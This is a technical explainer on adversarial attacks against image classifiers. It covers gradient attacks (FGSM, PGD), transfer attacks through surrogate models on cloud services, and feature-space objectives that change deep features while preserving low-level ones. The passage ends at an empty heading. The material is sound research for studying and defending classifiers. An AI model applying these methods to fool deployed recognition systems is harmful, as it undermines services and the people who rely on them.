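# Adversarial attacks that keep an image's low-level features and change its high-level features

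## Background: adversarial examples, gradient attacks and layers of features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied targets are image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a score for each possible label ("cat", "keyboard", "tennis ball"). A person still sees a cat in the altered picture, but the classifier gives some other label the highest score. Most methods for making such images use only the classifier's output scores. A smaller family also uses the network's internal features, the patterns its layers detect between the pixels and the label. An attacker using these methods tries to change the deep, class-related features while keeping the picture's edges, textures and coarse content roughly unchanged.

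Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would move an image to a chosen wrong label. In photographs, this change was often too small to see. The same altered image often fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data.

### Budgets, access and goals

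The perturbation budget defines "slightly" as a number. It is the largest change the attacker allows, and it depends on how one measures size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), each usually between 0 and 255. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest single change, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8 lets every number change by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every number by 8 gives an ℓ2 length of about 3,104. An ℓ2 budget of that size would also allow 148 of the numbers to change from 0 to 255 if the rest stayed the same. An ℓ2 budget can therefore permit a few glaring spots, while a small ℓ∞ budget permits only a faint grain over the whole picture.

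Neither norm models human vision. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the ℓ∞ budget as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left fuller notions of similarity to future work.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and in their goal. A white-box attacker has the target network's parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients, but can often submit images and see the network's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds a gray-box range in between, which includes attackers who know the network's architecture but not its parameters. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, which is usually harder to get.

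### One step along the gradient, then many

An attacker with white-box access can find out, for every number in the image, whether raising it would make the classifier's error worse. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the answers in a single pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

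$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of numbers, $x'$ is the adversarial image, $y$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, which the attacker does not change. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. A loss like this, which depends only on the output scores, is a class loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, positive where raising that value raises the loss. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1 or, if the entry is zero, 0, and $\varepsilon$ is the ℓ∞ budget. The attack therefore moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient entry up or down by the full budget at the same time.

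A targeted attack replaces the label in the loss with the label the attacker wants, $c$, and changes the plus sign to a minus sign, so the step lowers the loss for $c$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both changes.

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, c)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why such a crude step works starts from a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the sum by $w^\top \eta$. If the attacker sets $\eta = \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$, every change raises the sum, and the total increase is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$ however large the image is, but its effect on the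 sum grows with $n$. In the 224-by-224 image, changing every value by one level in this way shifts the sum as much as changing a single value of average weight by 150,528 levels. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its expected dot product with any fixed set of weights is zero.

For a linear classifier this argument is exact. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had 1.6% error on the original images and 99% under FGSM, with $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range. That is a large budget, but a person can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white. Deep networks are not linear, but the hypothesis is that they behave linearly enough over short distances for FGSM to work on them too. In a well-known example, GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after FGSM changed each value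 by about one brightness level.

FGSM's inventors built it for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it makes no attempt to find the smallest perturbation that would do, and that several smaller steps give better results. The reason is easy to see. The gradient at the original image describes the loss close to that image, and by the end of a full-sized step the slope may have turned. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a short step, brings the image back inside the budget if it has strayed, computes a fresh gradient, and repeats:

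$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The superscript $t$ counts steps, so $x^t$ is the image after $t$ of them, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $x+S$ is the set of images the attacker may end up with. $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces an image outside that set with the nearest one inside it. (The update as Mądry and colleagues print it has the gradient at $x$, but the method depends on taking it at the current image $x^t$.)

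With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value so that it differs from the original by no more than the budget. Suppose a value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 3. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection clips to 108. If the gradient changes sign at the next step, the value drops to 105. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection scales down the whole perturbation until its length fits the budget. In both cases, the attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 255 so the result is still an image.

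Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss in an untargeted attack, which is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the starting point by running PGD from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each of five test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much better solutions than PGD does. Their result concerns the class loss, and an attacker who uses another loss in the same loop gets different steps.

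### Attacking a model through a stand-in

FGSM and PGD both need the model's gradients, which the owner of a commercial classifier does not release. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the adversarial example on a surrogate model that they hold themselves (also called a substitute or shadow model), and then tries it on the unknown target model.

Suppose the target is an online service that accepts a photograph and returns labels. The attacker first downloads or trains their own classifier, called the surrogate, that recognises cats. They feed it a photograph of a cat and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the photograph. They then run, say, ten steps of PGD within a budget of 8 levels, until the surrogate's top label is "dog", and upload the resulting image to the service. If the service's top label is anything other than "cat", the untargeted attack has worked.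 The attacker crafted the image without accessing the service's parameters or querying it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the same sequence, and notes that the two models can differ in architecture and training data as long as both learned the same task.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on factors such as the two models and the dataset. One common observation is that different models learn partly overlapping decision boundaries, which may explain why examples transfer at all.

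Such figures depend on which images the denominator includes. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the fooling rate that counts only images that already fooled the surrogate. If 80 of 100 images fool the surrogate and 40 of those also fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%, although only 40 of the original 100 fooled both models.

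### PSNR and SSIM

An attack that wrecks the picture proves little, so authors usually report how close the adversarial image is to the original. The simpler of the two usual scores is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, computes it as

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

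where MAX is the highest possible pixel value, 255, and MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences over all pixels and all three colours. Higher means closer. If every value changes by exactly 8 levels, the MSE is 64, the ratio is 65,025 / 64 ≈ 1,016, and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. It follows that an ℓ∞ budget sets a floor under the PSNR: no perturbation within a budget of 8 can score below 30.1 dB, and each doubling of the budget lowers the floor by about 6 dB.

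PSNR ignores where the errors fall and what pattern they make. *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two images in small windows. In each window it compares average brightness, contrast and structure, meaning the pattern that remains once brightness and contrast are removed. It multiplies the three results and averages over all windows. The score runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the images are identical (*DSSIM*, 2022). According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021), the brightness comparison is roughly relative, so a given change lowers the score less in a bright area than in a dark one.

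PSNR and SSIM can disagree badly. Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways and tuned each distortion to an MSE of 210, so all five had a PSNR of 24.9 dB. But SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression. Similarly, an FGSM attack that changes each value of an image by +8 or −8 gives the same PSNR as adding 8 to every value, if no value goes past the end of the scale. But the attack disturbs the image's structure, most of all in smooth regions such as sky, while the uniform shift leaves it intact.

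### What early and late layers respond to

PSNR and SSIM compare images by their pixels. Two images can also be compared by the outputs they produce at each layer of a network. The image classifiers in this literature are usually convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the previous layer's output. A layer's output for a given image is called its feature map. It is a stack of grids, one per filter, and each grid records how strongly its filter responded at each position.

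Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took a trained network, found the images that made a given filter respond most, and traced the response back through the layers to the pixels that had caused it. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. A small shift of the image changed the first layer's output drastically but the top layer's much less. Goodman illustrates the same idea with a picture of a cat, in which the first convolutional layer detects edges and lines and the last detects eyes and a nose.

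Low-level features are the edges, colours, textures and coarse brightness that early layers or simple image measures capture. High-level features are the object parts and other class-related patterns that deep layers capture. The boundary between them is a convention. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) starts from the observation that first-layer features look much the same whatever the network's task, while last-layer features belong to particular classes, and asks whether the change happens at one layer or over several. Papers also disagree about texture. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) counts it among the low-level features of lower layers, whereas *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) places simple textures in higher layers. The 2018 paper also warns that such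 interpretations are subjective, since they usually rest on researchers' own inspection of the pictures.

A layer's depth is also an imperfect guide to what its features represent. One fifth-layer filter in the network that Zeiler and Fergus examined responded to the grass in the background, not to the objects in front of it. An attacker who changes deep features may therefore change the network's response to the background as well as to the objects.

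The attacks studied here are designed to change an image's high-level features enough that the classifier mislabels it, while keeping its low-level features within a small distance of the original's.

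## How feature terms change the steps of projected gradient descent

PGD can only increase a number, so an attacker who wants to change deep features and keep low-level ones has to combine both aims in one formula. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020) gives the aims in words when it describes FFL-PGD, an attack on cloud image classifiers: less difference from the original image in low-level features, more difference in high-level ones. A general formula for this is

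$$Q(x') = L(\theta, x', y) + \beta\,\lVert H(x')-H(x)\rVert_2^2 - \lambda\,\lVert G(x')-G(x)\rVert_2^2$$

and the attacker looks for the image $x'$ with the largest $Q$ inside the pixel budget. $L$ is the class loss from before. $H(x)$ is the feature map of one deep layer, written out as a list of numbers, and $G(x)$ is some low-level measure of the image, such as a blurred copy or an early layer's feature map. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are zero or positive. The part with $\beta$ is the high-level term, which rewards change in deep features. The part with $\lambda$ is the low-level term, which penalises change in low-level content.

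Published attacks often leave out part of this. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) uses only a deep-feature distance, with no class loss. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) attacks deep features and constrains the image's low frequencies, which are its gradual changes in brightness and colour.

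### One iteration

Before the loop starts, the attacker runs the original image through the surrogate model once and stores $H(x)$ and $G(x)$. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Run the current image $x^t$ through the network, keep the output scores and the deep layer's feature map, and compute $G(x^t)$.
2. Compute the class loss and the two distances from the stored values.
3. Find the gradient of each term with respect to the pixel values.
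4. Add the three gradients, using the weights $\beta$ and $-\lambda$.
5. Take the sign of the sum, step and clip, as in ordinary PGD.

In practice, software merges steps 3 and 4, because one backward pass through the whole objective gives the gradient of the sum. By the chain rule, that gradient is

$$\nabla Q(x') = \nabla L + 2\beta\,A^\top\big(H(x')-H(x)\big) - 2\lambda\,B^\top\big(G(x')-G(x)\big)$$

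$A$ is the Jacobian of the deep layer at $x'$, a table with a row for each deep feature and a column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the row's feature changes as the column's pixel value rises. $B$ is the same kind of table for the low-level measure. The product $A^\top(H(x')-H(x))$ gives each pixel value a score, which is positive if raising that value would push the deep features further in the direction they have already moved.

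Backpropagation computes the product directly, so nobody builds these tables in full. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) estimates that storing the Jacobian of one early layer for a batch of 64 images would take about 30 terabytes.

Feature terms change only the loss in ordinary PGD. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues) adds two terms to the class loss: a deep-feature distance and a term that favours smooth perturbations. When both terms have zero weight, the attack becomes the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start.

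Clipping puts a hard limit on low-level change regardless of the loss, so an attack with $\lambda = 0$ still keeps the image close to the original by one crude measure. A low-level term penalizes some perturbations within that limit more than others. For example, brightening the whole picture by 8 levels and adding a fine checkerboard of +8 and −8 are equally large changes under the ℓ∞ norm. If $G$ is a blurred copy of the image, the term penalizes the brightening heavily and the checkerboard hardly at all, because blurring averages the checkerboard away.

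### Why the feature terms do nothing at the clean image

If the attack starts at the original image, so that $x' = x$, then $H(x')-H(x)$ is zero and the high-level term adds nothing to the gradient. The low-level term adds nothing either, because a squared distance from the original is smallest at the original, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum.

Some attacks use the plain distance $\lVert H(x')-H(x)\rVert_2$ instead of its square. Its gradient is

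$$A^\top\,\frac{H(x')-H(x)}{\lVert H(x')-H(x)\rVert_2}$$

which at the clean image is zero divided by zero. The plain distance has a sharp point there, like $|z|$ at $z=0$, so it has no gradient at all. Depending on the software, the attacker gets back zeros or an invalid value.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem with a different distance in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. To train smoother networks, they wanted to find the small perturbation that most changes a network's output probabilities. They pointed out that the one-step approximation behind FGSM fails here because the gradient at zero perturbation is always zero. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) derives the same result for the cosine distance between representations of voices, and *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot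 Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) does so for a network that classifies radio signals. The argument holds for any smooth measure of difference that is smallest when nothing has changed.

So the class loss alone decides the first step from a clean image. With squared distances, a one-step attack returns exactly the FGSM image for any $\beta$ and $\lambda$, and an attack with several steps can benefit from the feature terms only after the first. Zhou and colleagues start at the clean image and take five steps. They added the deep-feature distance because the gradient of the class loss becomes extremely small on its way back through many layers, but their first step still depends on that gradient alone. The sign function makes up for the gradient's small size, provided it has not shrunk to zero. Goodman prints the ordinary PGD update for FFL-PGD and mentions no random start, so the class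 loss alone decides the first step there too.

Without a class loss, an attack that starts from the clean image never moves, because the gradient there is zero and so is its sign. One remedy is to change the image slightly before computing the first gradient. Naseer and colleagues add random noise to the input to create a difference in features that later steps can enlarge. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, includes an attack that maximises the divergence from the clean image's output. It starts from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness level.

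Such faint noise is enough when the distance is the only term, because the sign step turns even a tiny gradient into a full-sized step. It may not be enough when the sum also includes a class loss. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to how far the features have moved, so after faint noise it is tiny and the class loss still determines nearly every sign. The influence of the high-level term then grows during the run. The gradient of a plain distance does not fade near the clean image, so the high-level term can have its full effect as soon as the image has moved at all.

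Ordinary PGD often has a much larger random start anyway. Mądry and colleagues started each run at a random point anywhere within the perturbation budget, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does the same. With a start that large, the deep features have already moved a good distance before the first step.

Where the noise happens to point matters less than one might expect. For small perturbations $\delta$, the change in deep features is roughly $A\delta$, so the attacker wants the $\delta$ within the budget that makes $A\delta$ longest. Khrulkov and Oseledets solve this type of problem with a power method, which starts from an arbitrary vector and improves it by repeated multiplication. For an ℓ∞ budget and a Euclidean feature distance, each round of their method comes to

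$$\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(A^\top A\,\delta)$$

This is the same as a full-length sign step on the squared feature distance, as long as the network behaves linearly. One step from a random start is therefore one round of the power method. Miyato and colleagues, who used an ℓ2 budget, found that a single round was enough for good results on their benchmarks.

If $\delta$ is a solution, so is $-\delta$, because the feature changes $A\delta$ and $-A\delta$ have the same distance. Two random starts can therefore lead to opposite perturbations, and one may fool the classifier when the other does not. This is one reason to restart the attack several times and keep the best result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses three restarts when it measures robustness, though it uses the class loss.

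Another remedy is to measure the distance from something other than the clean image. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes one such attack, the feature adversary. It pulls the image's deep features towards those of another image while keeping the pixels within an ℓ∞ budget. The two images start with different features, so the distance between them normally has a nonzero gradient from the first step. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) trains small classifiers on a network's intermediate layers and increases their classification losses instead of a distance. These losses have no minimum at the clean image that would flatten the gradient.

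An attacker can also change the terms' weights during the run. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) adds a term based on the clean image's output and lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so that it guides the early steps and has no effect at the end. For a term that measures distance from the clean image, this schedule would need a random start. Otherwise the run would start at the clean image, where the term's gradient is zero, and the term would have no effect on the first step, when its weight is highest.

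### A two-pixel example

An image with two pixels is enough to show how the high-level and low-level terms trade off. Let the attacker change them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each between −1 and 1. The deep layer has one feature, which changes by $3\delta_1+\delta_2$, and the low-level measure is total brightness, which changes by $\delta_1+\delta_2$. Leave out the class loss and set $\beta = 1$. The objective is then

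$$Q = (3\delta_1+\delta_2)^2 - \lambda(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2$$

| Weight λ | Best (δ₁, δ₂) | Deep change | Low-level change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| towards infinity | towards (1, −1) | towards 2 | towards 0 |

At $\lambda=3$, for instance, the point (1, 1) scores 16 − 12 = 4, while (1, 0) scores 9 − 3 = 6. Reversing the signs of both coordinates gives an equally good answer in every row.

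Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 has no effect. The attacker would like to change the second pixel by more than 1, and the budget stops them before the penalty does. Above 2, the best $\delta_1$ stays at 1 and the best $\delta_2$ is $(3-\lambda)/(\lambda-1)$. Each unit of low-level change the attacker gives up now costs one unit of deep change. But they never have to give up all of it, because

$$3\delta_1+\delta_2 = (\delta_1+\delta_2) + 2\delta_1$$

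Brightening the first pixel by 1 and darkening the second by 1 leaves total brightness alone and still moves the deep feature by 2.

An attack can change high-level features while keeping low-level ones only if some perturbation does both. If the deep feature changed by $3\delta_1+3\delta_2$ instead, the objective would be $(9-\lambda)(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2$. For any $\lambda$ below 9, the attack would be as strong as it is without the penalty, and for any $\lambda$ above 9, it would leave the deep feature unchanged. No value of $\lambda$ would produce a large deep change with a small low-level one.

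### What the sign step does to the weights

The table shows where the best points are, but PGD has to reach them in steps of fixed length. For $\lambda = 3$ the gradient is $(12\delta_1, -4\delta_2)$, which is zero at the clean image, so the run starts at (0.1, 0.1) instead, with a step size of 0.25. The gradient there is (1.2, −0.4), so the first pixel goes up by 0.25 and the second goes down by 0.25, although the first entry is three times the size of the second. The run continues through (0.35, −0.15), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.85, −0.15) to (1, 0.1), where clipping keeps the first pixel at 1. After that, the second pixel alternates between 0.1 and −0.15 and never reaches its best value, 0. Smaller steps towards the end would fix this, and Yu and colleagues note that a shrinking step size can improve the success rate of PGD-type attacks in general.

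The weights affect each step only through the signs of the gradient's components. At (0.1, 0.1), the gradient is $(2.4-0.4\lambda,\; 0.8-0.4\lambda)$, so every $\lambda$ between 2 and 6 gives the same step. Multiplying the whole objective by 1,000 doesn't change the step either. A new weight alters the step only at pixel values where it reverses the sign of the summed gradient. In an image with 150,528 values, a small increase in $\lambda$ may reverse a few signs and a larger increase many, so the effect on the whole image can be gradual even though each pixel value changes direction abruptly.

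Discarding the sizes of the gradient's components can also trap the attack in a cycle. With $\lambda=8$, the gradient at (0.1, 0.1) is (−0.8, −2.4). A sign step lowers both pixels equally, to (−0.15, −0.15), where both gradient signs reverse, so the next step returns to (0.1, 0.1). A step along the raw gradient would lower the second pixel three times as far as the first. With a multiplier of 0.05, it would reach (0.06, −0.02), and from there the two pixel values move apart, towards a good solution.

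In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that using the sign of the gradient made the attack slightly stronger than using the raw gradient. They tested a classifier trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using only the class loss, seven steps and a budget of 8 levels out of 255. With the sign, 86.9% of the perturbation's values ended at the edge of the budget, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 43.19%. With raw gradients, 59.1% reached the edge and accuracy was 44.54%. Their own variant uses raw gradients but lets a hidden copy of the perturbation exceed the budget, and clips it only when computing the gradient and at the end. It lowered accuracy to 42.88%, with 70.6% of values at the edge.

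The differences in accuracy are small, but sign steps clearly fill the budget, and the strongest of the three attacks did not fill it the most. Filling the budget is more of a concern with a low-level term, since its best points may lie inside the budget for many pixels, as $\delta_2$ does at $\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda = 5$.

### A penalty or a hard constraint

The attacker could forbid low-level changes above some limit $c$ instead of subtracting a penalty. In the two-pixel example, a limit of 1 gives (1, 0), the same answer as $\lambda = 3$, and a limit of 0.5 gives the same answer as $\lambda = 5$. For every $\lambda \ge 2$, the matching limit is $c = 2/(\lambda-1)$.

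The match holds only for this image. If the deep feature responds twice as strongly on a second image, changing by $6\delta_1+2\delta_2$, the best point with $\lambda=3$ becomes (1, 1), and the low-level change doubles from 1 to 2. With a limit of 1, the best point is still (1, 0). An attacker who uses one $\lambda$ for a whole set of images will therefore alter some of them more visibly than others. A hard limit prevents this, but the attacker has to enforce it.

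Clipping enforces a pixel budget, but there is no such simple formula for a distance that a neural network computes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) presents two attacks that enforce the same bound on such a distance, one with a projection and the other with a penalty. Both raise a class loss while keeping the image close to the original in a network's feature maps, which stand in for human perception. PPGD returns the image to the bound after every step, using an approximate projection. LPA subtracts $\lambda\max(0, d-\epsilon)$ from the loss, where $d$ is the feature distance and $\epsilon$ the bound, so the penalty is zero while the image is within the bound. LPA begins with $\lambda=0.01$ and runs the optimisation five times, multiplying $\lambda$ by ten whenever a run ends outside the bound. If the final image is still outside, LPA projects it back.

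LPA was a stronger attack than PPGD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist this kind of attack kept 29.2% accuracy under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA. The two attacks also calculate their steps differently, so the gap does not come only from the choice between a penalty and a projection. A faster version of LPA raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 within a single run and skips the final projection. It can end outside the bound, so Laidlaw and colleagues use it to train networks but rule it out for measuring robustness.

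The earlier Carlini–Wagner attack also searches for a weight. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a misclassification term, and finds the constant for each image by a modified binary search. Papernot and colleagues note that this makes the attack powerful but often much slower than others, and that fixing the constant speeds it up.

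## Ways to drive high-level features away from the original

The high-level term in the general formula rewards the squared distance between the altered image's deep features and the original's. Researchers have tried several other terms in its place. For any such term $T$, the chain rule gives the pixel gradient as

$$\nabla_{x'} T = A^\top p, \qquad p = \frac{\partial T}{\partial H(x')}$$

The Jacobian $A$ depends only on the network and the current image, so for a given image and layer the attacks differ only in the push, $p$. The push has one number per deep feature, which is positive if increasing that feature would increase the term.

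To compare the pushes, suppose the deep layer has just three features, which respond to grass, a dog's ear and a wheel. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, their values are (6, 2, 1).

### Matching another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the feature adversary. With a guide image $x_g$, whose deep features the attack copies, and a pixel budget $\delta$, the problem is

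$$\min_{x'} \lVert H(x')-H(x_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty < \delta$$

The attack lowers this distance, so the push on the features is $2(H(x_g)-H(x'))$. If the guide is a car image with features (1, 0, 5), the push on the dog photograph's features is (−10, −4, 8), which lowers the grass and ear responses and raises the wheel response.

"Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations" describes an attack that slightly alters one photograph so that its high-level features match those of another, the guide. The paper tests the attack on Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, at FC7, the last layer before the class scores. Each pixel value could change by at most 10 levels out of 255. In 100 random pairs of photographs, the classifier never gave the altered image the original's label, and in 95 it gave the guide's label, although the loss used no labels.

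Sabour and colleagues also measured how many active (nonzero) features the altered image shared with the original, as a percentage of those active in either. The overlap was 78% in the first convolutional layer, 60% in the third, 33% in the fifth and 12% in FC7. Limiting the pixel changes, with no loss term to preserve low-level features, therefore kept the early layers much closer to the original than the late ones. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest-change attack, which targets the label, left higher overlaps of 94%, 85%, 70% and 39% in the same layers, though its smaller perturbations may explain part of the difference.

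Two of their control experiments help interpret large feature changes. In the first, they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original image. At least about 80% of the distance to the guide always remained, whereas with the real network and a budget of 10 levels, 12% of the FC7 distance remained on average. The linear approximation behind the power method therefore isn't accurate enough over a move this long, and the attacker has to keep recomputing the Jacobian. In the second, they gave Caffenet random orthonormal weights, and again about 12% remained. Deep features in an untrained network aren't tied to any class, so moving them a long way isn't in itself evidence that an attack has changed something class-related.

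On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) aimed to make other networks predict the chosen class. Their Activation Attack minimises the plain distance between the altered image's features and those of a target image. It uses sign steps with momentum, so each step follows the sign of a running sum of past gradients. They kept a small library of images for each class, chose a target class at random, and used the image from that class whose features lay furthest from the original's.

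The attack was computed on a DenseNet-121 surrogate and tested on a ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of about 18 levels. It was compared with a momentum attack on the class loss.

| Dataset | Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Class loss | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | Class loss | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet | Activation Attack | 80.6% | 2.6% |

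These figures somewhat favour the Activation Attack because they come from whichever of the tested layers transferred best. Even so, on ImageNet, copying a target image's features worked well for causing a wrong label but hardly at all for producing a particular one. Inkawhich and colleagues found that no layer of their ImageNet surrogate separated the classes well, so an image could approach one photograph's features without entering a large region that belonged to the photograph's class.

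Later versions dealt with this by relying less on a single photograph. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) learns how each class's features are distributed at a layer. According to Gu and colleagues, the attacker then raises the probability that the altered image's features come from the chosen class. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) uses several layers at once and reports two to three times the targeted transfer of earlier feature-space methods on ImageNet.

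### Moving away from the original's features

An untargeted attacker can do without a guide and reward any departure from the original. Zhou and colleagues do this in Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), whose feature term is

$$\sum_{d} \big\lVert R(H_d(x')) - R(H_d(x)) \big\rVert_2, \qquad R(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,|z|^{0.5}$$

where $H_d$ is the feature map of layer $d$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The square root keeps a few large responses from dominating the distance. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 counts as 0.1, the same as a rise from 0.64 to 0.81.

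The sum usually runs over all the network's layers, although Zhou and colleagues used only some of them for the very deep ResNets. The rescaling is meant to make the layers contribute equally. The term therefore rewards changes to edges and colours as well as to object parts, so it is not strictly a high-level feature term.

TAP's class loss uses the network's own prediction as the label. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the full attack cut Inception-v4's accuracy from 97.6% to 22.1%. The basic iterative method, which uses the class loss alone, cut it to 67.7%. When Zhou and colleagues removed TAP's smoothness penalty, the feature term still lowered accuracy greatly on ordinary networks, but only slightly on networks trained to resist attacks.

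TAP lost its advantage with VGG16 as the surrogate. It left Inception-v4 with 28.1% accuracy, while the basic iterative method left it with 24.5%. The feature distance was meant to compensate for shrinking gradients, but VGG16 has relatively few layers, and its gradients were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the deeper networks.

### Enlarging a change that already works

A distance from the original counts only how far the features have moved. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, also fix where they should go. They first run an ordinary attack, such as the basic iterative method, and record the change $u$ it makes to the features of one layer. Then they go back to the original image and maximise

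$$u^\top \big(H(x')-H(x)\big)$$

This is their projection loss with the sign reversed. It equals the fixed length of $u$ times the length of the new feature change times the cosine of the angle between them. A new change can therefore deviate from the first attack's direction if it is long enough to compensate. Huang and colleagues wanted this trade-off because a longer perturbation in pixel space is more visible, while features can move much further with the pixels still inside the budget.

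The push is $u$ at every step. If the first attack moved the dog photograph's features to (6, 1, 2), the push is (0, −1, 1). Because the push does not shrink to zero at the original image, the attack can start there without random noise or a class loss.

For a fair comparison, Huang and colleagues ran the ordinary attack and their own method for 20 steps each. Their method used the ordinary attack for the first 10 steps and the projection loss for the last 10. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet18 as the surrogate, the momentum attack reduced DenseNet121's accuracy to 35.1%, and the projection loss reduced it to 30.4%. On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TAP reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 36.3%, and the projection loss reduced it to 15.2%. No code for TAP was available, so they rebuilt it, and their version may be weaker than the original.

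To choose a layer without consulting any target, they attacked each layer they could and divided the length of the new feature change by the length of $u$ at every layer. The latest attacked layer that still produced a peak in this ratio was usually the best or close to it.

They also tested how much the quality of the direction $u$ matters. They built a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks at once and used its feature change as $u$. Transfer improved substantially, mostly when they attacked early layers. A real attacker could not do this, since it requires access to the target networks, but it shows that a better direction helps when the loss stays the same. A second version of the loss, which weights length and direction separately, improved on the first by only about one percentage point and had to be retuned for each target.

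### Flattening the feature map

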